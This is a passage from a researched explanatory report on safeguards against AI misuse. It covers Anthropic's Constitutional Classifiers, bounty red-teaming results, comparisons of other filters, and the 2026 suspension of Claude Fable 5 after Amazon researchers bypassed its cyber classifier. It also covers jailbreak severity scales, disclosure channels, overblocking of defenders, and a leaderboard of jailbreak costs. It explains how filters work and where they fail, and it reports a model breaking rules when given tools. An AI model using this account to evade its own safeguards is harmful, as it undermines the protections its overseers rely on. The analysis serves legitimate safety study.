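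That leaves the job to governments. In the United States, screening was still largely voluntary in early 2026. Rules written in 2024 were meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require sellers to screen. The European Commission proposed its own legal requirements in December 2025.

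Even compulsory screening would have to work better than the action against the banks. A complaint that closed a pharmacy's account within 30 days was a success, even though the pharmacy kept selling in the meantime, but a DNA company has to catch a dangerous order before it ships. Screening is also a filter, with false positives and false negatives, and it doesn't help with misuse that needs no DNA, such as breaking into computer networks.

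The profit formula doesn't apply to someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake, because that person has no revenue to cut and may be willing to lose money on every attempt. The pharmacies had to get paid thousands of times, so each closed account reduced their income and made the next bank harder to find, but someone planning an attack may need a supplier only once.

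## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Cutting off income doesn't deter someone who isn't trying to make money, so an AI developer depends more on blocking dangerous answers. The best-documented filter is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic worries about these most because a person without scientific training would need correct, detailed help with many steps to build such a weapon.

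### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list included explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals. In a shorter example from Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

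A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for the categories on both lists. The researchers used other programs to translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. They added harmless requests from contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole collection. Graham needed thousands of real spams to train his filter, but Anthropic can cover a new subject by editing the rules and generating more examples. The allowed list is essential for limiting wrongful refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would flag chemistry in general.

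The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading before the answer was finished.

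### The first tests

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, or authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about weapons. Participants spent roughly 4,700 hours trying over two months. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none described one that got more than five answered in full detail.

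But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was too strict to release. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a much longer list of allowed content. They tested it on 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts. 86% succeeded when Claude had only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

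These results come from two different systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that was too strict to use, while the usable one had faced only automated attacks. The usable filter's low refusal rate also depended on covering only one subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to every type of weapon the prototype covered, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

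In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The company pointed out that a real attacker would have a harder task, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. In normal use, Anthropic could also investigate suspicious accounts and retrain the classifiers, which it left unchanged all week.

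Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues based their choice on an estimate of how likely a partial jailbreak is to get someone through a complex process. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

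The steps may not be independent, though. Jailbreaks succeeded on one test question in only four reports and on another in more than 30. An attacker could also look up some steps elsewhere, so a partial jailbreak might be enough if it covered the steps that were hardest to find. Willison's objection seems right for an attacker who already has some expertise, and weaker for the complete novice that Anthropic had in mind.

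### Checking both sides of the conversation

Further testing found attacks that succeeded because each classifier examined only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that these attacks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Graham's idea that a disguise would spoil the spammer's message therefore fits these jailbreaks better than it fit spam. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

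Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then developed two designs that need less compute. In the table, a vulnerability is serious if one jailbreak got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
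|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate of the old design, but the numbers are small. If the two designs were equally weak and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

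The tests also changed between designs. In the tests for the last two rows, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made their task easier. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. The falling rate of discovery is encouraging, but it doesn't precisely measure how much each design improved on the one before.

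### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the two-stage cascade used a smaller classifier to check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. If checking everything with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 of a unit for the first stage and 1/10 for the second, or 0.43 in total. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, even though it uses much less compute per exchange than the second. Newer models and more efficient software helped reduce total compute by a factor of 5.4.

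The first stage can produce many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything itself and only passes what it flags to the second stage. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a customer's request to a manager. Because the second stage never examines an attack that the first one misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

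Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the cascade as the production system and cites this result as evidence that it protects against universal jailbreaks. A footnote in the full paper adds that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty programme with hundreds of thousands of queries can miss weaknesses that better-equipped people find. Testing may also have missed weaknesses in the final system, although the paper reports no such jailbreaks for it.

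### Using the model's own activations

The final system replaced the small first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude computes while it writes. At each token, the probe multiplies each of these activations by a weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, the w's and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The filters that Lowd and Meek attacked also added up weights, but each weight belonged to a word, which a spammer could add or remove at will. A user can change Claude's activations only indirectly, by changing the conversation. Anthropic says this makes the probe harder to fool. That is plausible, but someone who found a way to change the activations could still evade it.

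The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe was more difficult, because each example had one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer can begin with the same sentences as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give that shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers therefore gave each token a weight

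weight = exp(z) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

where z is the probe's score before σ converts it to a probability. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of –3, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was almost as good as the larger of the two separate classifiers, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers, because the probe and the larger classifier shared fewer mistakes than the two classifiers did.

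In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. An exchange that the probe flags can therefore still be allowed if the classifier scores it as clearly harmless. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

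### How far refusals fell

According to Anthropic, refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The first is how much the 2025 chemical-weapons filter increased the refusal rate in 5,000 conversations. The second is the share of all requests that the final system flagged during a month of traffic to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of those requests may have been harmful.

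Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the old design on real traffic, and it refused 0.073% of that traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than either intermediate design. The drop in computation is therefore a much clearer achievement than the drop in refusals.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. If 1% of requests concern chemistry or biology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses 5% of those requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filter might therefore refuse a chemist regularly even though it would never refuse most people.

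### Tests of other filters

Anthropic wrote the questions for its bounty programmes and decided which answers counted. Xin and colleagues independently tested similar filters, but not Anthropic's. They collected 417 harmful requests and matched each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request about making a bomb might be paired with one about the history of bombs. The table shows how six filters performed on requests without jailbreaks.

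| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 99% | 14% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard blocked everything, so it would "detect" any jailbreak. This weakens the finding that at least one filter could catch nearly every attack. The finding still has support from o3, which let through less than 5% of attacks in most of the tests. But o3 also blocked one in seven harmless requests and took more than 250 times as long as LlamaGuard. The harmless requests were unusually close to forbidden ones, so these filters would probably block a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

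Xin and colleagues also ran a small test in which an automated attacker tried to get past both OpenAI's moderation service and the refusal training of a small open model. When the attacker ignored the filter, 28.4% of its attacks succeeded. When it took the filter's decisions into account, 88.3% succeeded, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. It needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0.

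The researchers conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes, but an automated attacker can easily run an extra round or two. The filter they tested also missed almost a quarter of plain harmful requests, so a stronger one might resist attacks better. Anthropic's tests are more informative about how well filters resist attacks because its testers were trying to defeat the classifiers from the start.

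### Similarities to spam filters

Email providers also learned to start with checks that take little computation. Gmail examined a message's content only when the sender's score wasn't enough to classify it. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one. This makes sense for a service where almost all requests are harmless, because refusing even 5.5% of them at the first check would be unacceptable.

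SpamAssassin added up points from many tests, much as Anthropic adds up the scores of its probe and classifier. But SpamAssassin's signals were more varied. Headers and lists of bad links could expose a spam message whose wording looked innocent, whereas the probe and classifier both depend on the same conversation, so a good enough disguise might fool both. Account records could provide evidence from outside the conversation.

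Both kinds of filter also need retraining as attacks change, which Microsoft learned with Hotmail. Anthropic can generate variations of a new attack quickly, but someone has to discover the attack first. Gmail's users reported missed spam for free, while Anthropic pays people to find missed jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company moved its testers straight from one programme to another in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think regular human testing will remain essential, because developers who rely on automated tests may build a filter that does well only on those tests.

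False positives are the main limit on both kinds of filter. Anthropic's researchers fixed the false positive rate before comparing how many attacks each classifier stopped, as Fumera and colleagues did in their tests on image spam. They set most of the classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Any of these classifiers could have stopped more attacks at a stricter setting, as the prototype with the 44% refusal rate showed.

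Graham's improved filter wrongly blocked about 0.06% of his good mail, close to the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's final system refused. Graham could still find a blocked message in another folder, but a chatbot user whose request is refused gets no answer. Anthropic later chose a much wider safety margin in biology for Claude Fable 5 and accepted far more refusals.

### What the testers had reason to find

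Sharma and colleagues paid testers once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to look for anything better. The later programmes added a bonus for more complete answers. But $35,000 may be a small sum to someone with a serious plan, and a person who wants to use a jailbreak has good reason not to report it.

Some of the reported successes were also less dangerous than they looked. The best-scoring reports in the first programme mostly exploited the grading system, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected facts. Another report's apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A filter's security therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

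The published tests covered only weapons of mass destruction and put fixed questions to a chatbot. Other companies' results suggest that good performance on such tests may not carry over to models that act for the user. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), an input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. In chat, jailbreaks in users' messages succeeded in only 1% or 2% of tests. But the model broke the rules 30% of the time in AgentHarm, a test in which it can use tools to carry out harmful tasks. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) also describes filters outside the model as an additional layer of protection.

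OpenAI has applied similar methods to cybersecurity, where allowed and forbidden content are harder to separate because defenders also need to find and test security flaws. Its system resembles Anthropic's cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first check looks for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic check is simpler, but it also sends every ordinary question about the topic to the slower model.

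OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That count covers activity that is only potentially harmful, so a stricter threshold would also raise it. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could get in the way of harmless users, and it let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

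OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that the extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

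## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon got past one of these safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

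### From release to return

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers passed requests about sensitive subjects to the weaker Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

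Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought up the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. The Decoder reported that executives from other technology companies raised concerns too.

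At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide that night.

On 26 June the government allowed a first group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100, including federal agencies. By then Anthropic was working with officials on a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

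### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government could point to Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was therefore safe to release only if its safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a way around those safeguards had to be serious. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives this account and Anthropic's reply.

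Officials also had concerns beyond the jailbreak. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official said the government had tried to delay the release and wanted the model locked down until its own security agencies were better prepared. A patch would have met Sacks's condition for lifting the order, but it wouldn't have made those agencies better prepared. The White House also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

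According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, no leading company could release anything. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

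The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the flaw. According to several reports, Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Sacks may have treated this as part of the same refusal. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, so Anthropic had little time to produce a fix even if it wanted to.

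Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that critics saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was.

### Whether other models could do the same

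Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted ones. They got the model to do ordinary defensive work on this code, and needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that the model was working as intended and that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

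Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

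These results are good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the outcome. They are weaker evidence about what else the method could have done. Flaws that Haiku can exploit are easy, and the government feared that the same method might work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability. To settle the question, someone would have to try the method on much harder targets, and neither Anthropic's comparison nor Moussouris's account describes such a test.

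### A classifier for one technique

Anthropic and the government worked on a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards and the old ones that had led to the order and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

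SpamAssassin's developers kept adding new tests, and spammers then rewrote their messages to pass them. The repair resembles those tests. The 99% figure measures success only against the known technique. A trained classifier should recognise some variations that a fixed rule would miss, but Anthropic gave no figure for these.

A spam rule blocks more legitimate messages when honest people do the same thing as spammers. Hotmail could safely penalise letters written as numerical codes because legitimate senders rarely used them. Programmers, however, constantly ask AI models to find and fix mistakes in their code. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders, and the extra false positives partly support her prediction.

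Suppose users send 10 million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those stops 99. If it also flags one in a thousand harmless requests, it interrupts about 10,000 of them, or roughly 100 for every harmful request it stops. Anthropic published the share of attacks blocked but not the increase in false positives, so we can't calculate this ratio for the real classifier.

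### The safety margin

Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In a follow-up post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" tasks are those that both attackers and defenders do.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
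| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code to exploit flaws | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin mostly covers low-risk dual-use requests, along with some benign ones. It works as a buffer because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches tasks that are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic calls such a bypass a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, such as one kind of attack, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of dangerous behaviours.

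Anthropic classified Amazon's bypass as minor, which follows from its own definitions because weaker models could find the same flaws. But Anthropic also decides where the margin ends and real danger begins, so a company that wants to play down a jailbreak could set the margin too wide. Outsiders need to be able to check both where the margin ends and how the jailbreak was classified.

### A scale for severity

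Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale at the start of July. The scale uses four criteria to rate jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
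|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably get CJS-0. An official who believed the method could reach Mythos's abilities would give it a much higher score, so the scale shows where the two sides disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

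A rating can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that discovers Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, this would have counted as a severe jailbreak. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

CNAS had proposed a different set of four criteria a few days earlier. Three of them also cover how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it, but the fourth is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself. That matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and rate jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who should decide when a company and a government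 disagree.

The draft doesn't seem to have become an agreed standard. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for about two decades to rate ordinary software flaws. In August two researchers welcomed the draft but were still urging other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. Anthropic has adopted some of the draft's vocabulary. When it released Fable 5.1 around the start of September, it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak.

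### No bypass, or a quick response

During the suspension, Willison quoted a news report suggesting that Anthropic might have to make its models impossible to jailbreak, which the report said might not be achievable. AI Village proposed a different standard, based on the work of spam teams. It called a jailbreak of Fable inevitable and said the real test was how quickly and how well Anthropic repaired jailbreaks, disclosed or not. Its two measures are time-to-bypass and time-to-respond.

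Fable 5 failed the first standard on the day of its release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on it immediately. But 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Some of the improvement may reflect training against well-known techniques, but a standard that allows no bypasses would fail all three models alike. It would also penalize a wide safety margin, because the more harmless requests a company blocks, the more chances people have to bypass a block without doing any harm.

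Time-to-bypass depends on what counts as a bypass. Measured from the public release, it was zero days for the jailbreaks in 0DIN's collection and at most about two for Amazon's. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. But according to CNAS, the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days it had extended this to longer tasks in which the model acts for the user. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said on 30 June that nobody had found a complete one.

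No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have been publicly confirmed since then. In June a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only publicly available information. Anthropic later reported finding no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but that doesn't rule out a universal one, because a universal jailbreak that was hard to find and hard to use could score below the critical level.

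Time-to-respond is harder to calculate. Anthropic knew of Amazon's finding by about 11 June and announced the new classifier on 30 June, so the repair took no more than about 19 days. The classifier may have been ready sooner, since Anthropic also had to negotiate with the government. Nineteen days would be slow for a spam team, because Hotmail's spammers adapted to some new filters within a week. But the model was offline for most of that time, so attackers couldn't use the bypass. The suspension stopped the bypass within hours of the order, but it also blocked every harmless request.

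AI Village recommends responding first with a crude block and then with a retrained model. Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable 5 running and sent all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready. This would have annoyed programmers, but far less than losing the model. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted this, since at least one wanted more than a patch.

Response time is the better measure for a bypass like Amazon's, which did little harm while it lasted. A fast response is less reassuring for biological weapons, where an attacker might need to succeed only once. AI Village accepts that catastrophic abuse calls for a more expensive solution than constant repair. Defenders also can't respond to a bypass they haven't noticed, and AI Village says experienced teams spend most of their time on detection. Anthropic has promised to start work on the most severe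 jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Amazon could contact Anthropic directly, and its chief executive could speak to the White House. Most people who find jailbreaks have neither option. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when they report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with partly blacked-out evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

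OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce information about biological, chemical and similar weapons. But researchers must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a confidentiality agreement that bars them from publishing their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. The agreement may also prevent them from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies rate the findings themselves, and a company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to rate them low.

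After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this channel more open because of government pressure, and they want an equally open channel for jailbreaks related to weapons.

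They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, rate them by a common standard and tell every affected company and the relevant government agencies at once. The companies would have limited time for repairs before researchers could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took, giving outsiders the response times that AI Village wants to measure. Computer security has worked similarly since 1988, when a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute began passing reports of software flaws to the companies concerned.

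Google disagrees about how useful such programmes are. It says that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, and relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also found that Google's buttons let them complain about an answer but not explain the method behind it. Confidentiality is useful because a published jailbreak helps attackers until the company fixes it. A time limit on confidentiality would preserve most of that protection without letting a company hide the finding permanently.

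### Complaints about overblocking

Security workers had complained about Fable 5 even before the new classifier. One told SecurityBrief that ordinary defensive terms often triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, in far more than the 5% of sessions Anthropic had reported. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's figure was an average that included the many people who never ask about security. The figure also included every session in which a classifier intervened, rightly or wrongly, so the worker was wrong to treat it as a false positive rate.

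In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos, a security research group, argues that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, who can choose a model with fewer restrictions. The main example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model in July 2026. Its usual cloud model refused to help, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and lost time. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted one ready.

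This is a strong argument against blocking work that freely available models can do. It applies less to work that only the best models can do, since an attacker can't get that help elsewhere. Anthropic follows roughly this distinction. It wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the rest. As freely available models improve, fewer tasks will justify a block.

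Anthropic has since relaxed several of Fable's safeguards. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with health or school questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

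Fable 5.1 brought a bigger change for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of this drop comes from a rule change, not from the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Users may now ask the model to look for flaws in software, though not to write code that exploits them. The new rules therefore allow most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do in June, less than three months earlier.

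## What it costs to defeat an AI safeguard

Hearn judged Google's progress against fake accounts by their price in a Russian online shop. That price is a more independent measure than a catch rate, because an email provider can choose the test behind its catch rate but doesn't set the shop's prices. For AI safeguards, researchers have tried to estimate how much money or expert time an attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

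### Four models and one set of attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four leading models. The group ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model. The attacks combined 67 techniques, collected mostly from public sources. A program put together 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

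The jailbreak attempts sought help with five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and computer. Each domain had 72 harmful requests, and an attempt counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of the requests in any one domain. To save money, the researchers first tested each attempt on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, they tested it on 24 more, and they ran the full set only if it passed again.

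| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's $58 figure for attacking Grok is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and each jailbreak had to work in only one domain. None of the attacks was universal in biology on any of the four models. The full results therefore don't support the statement in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

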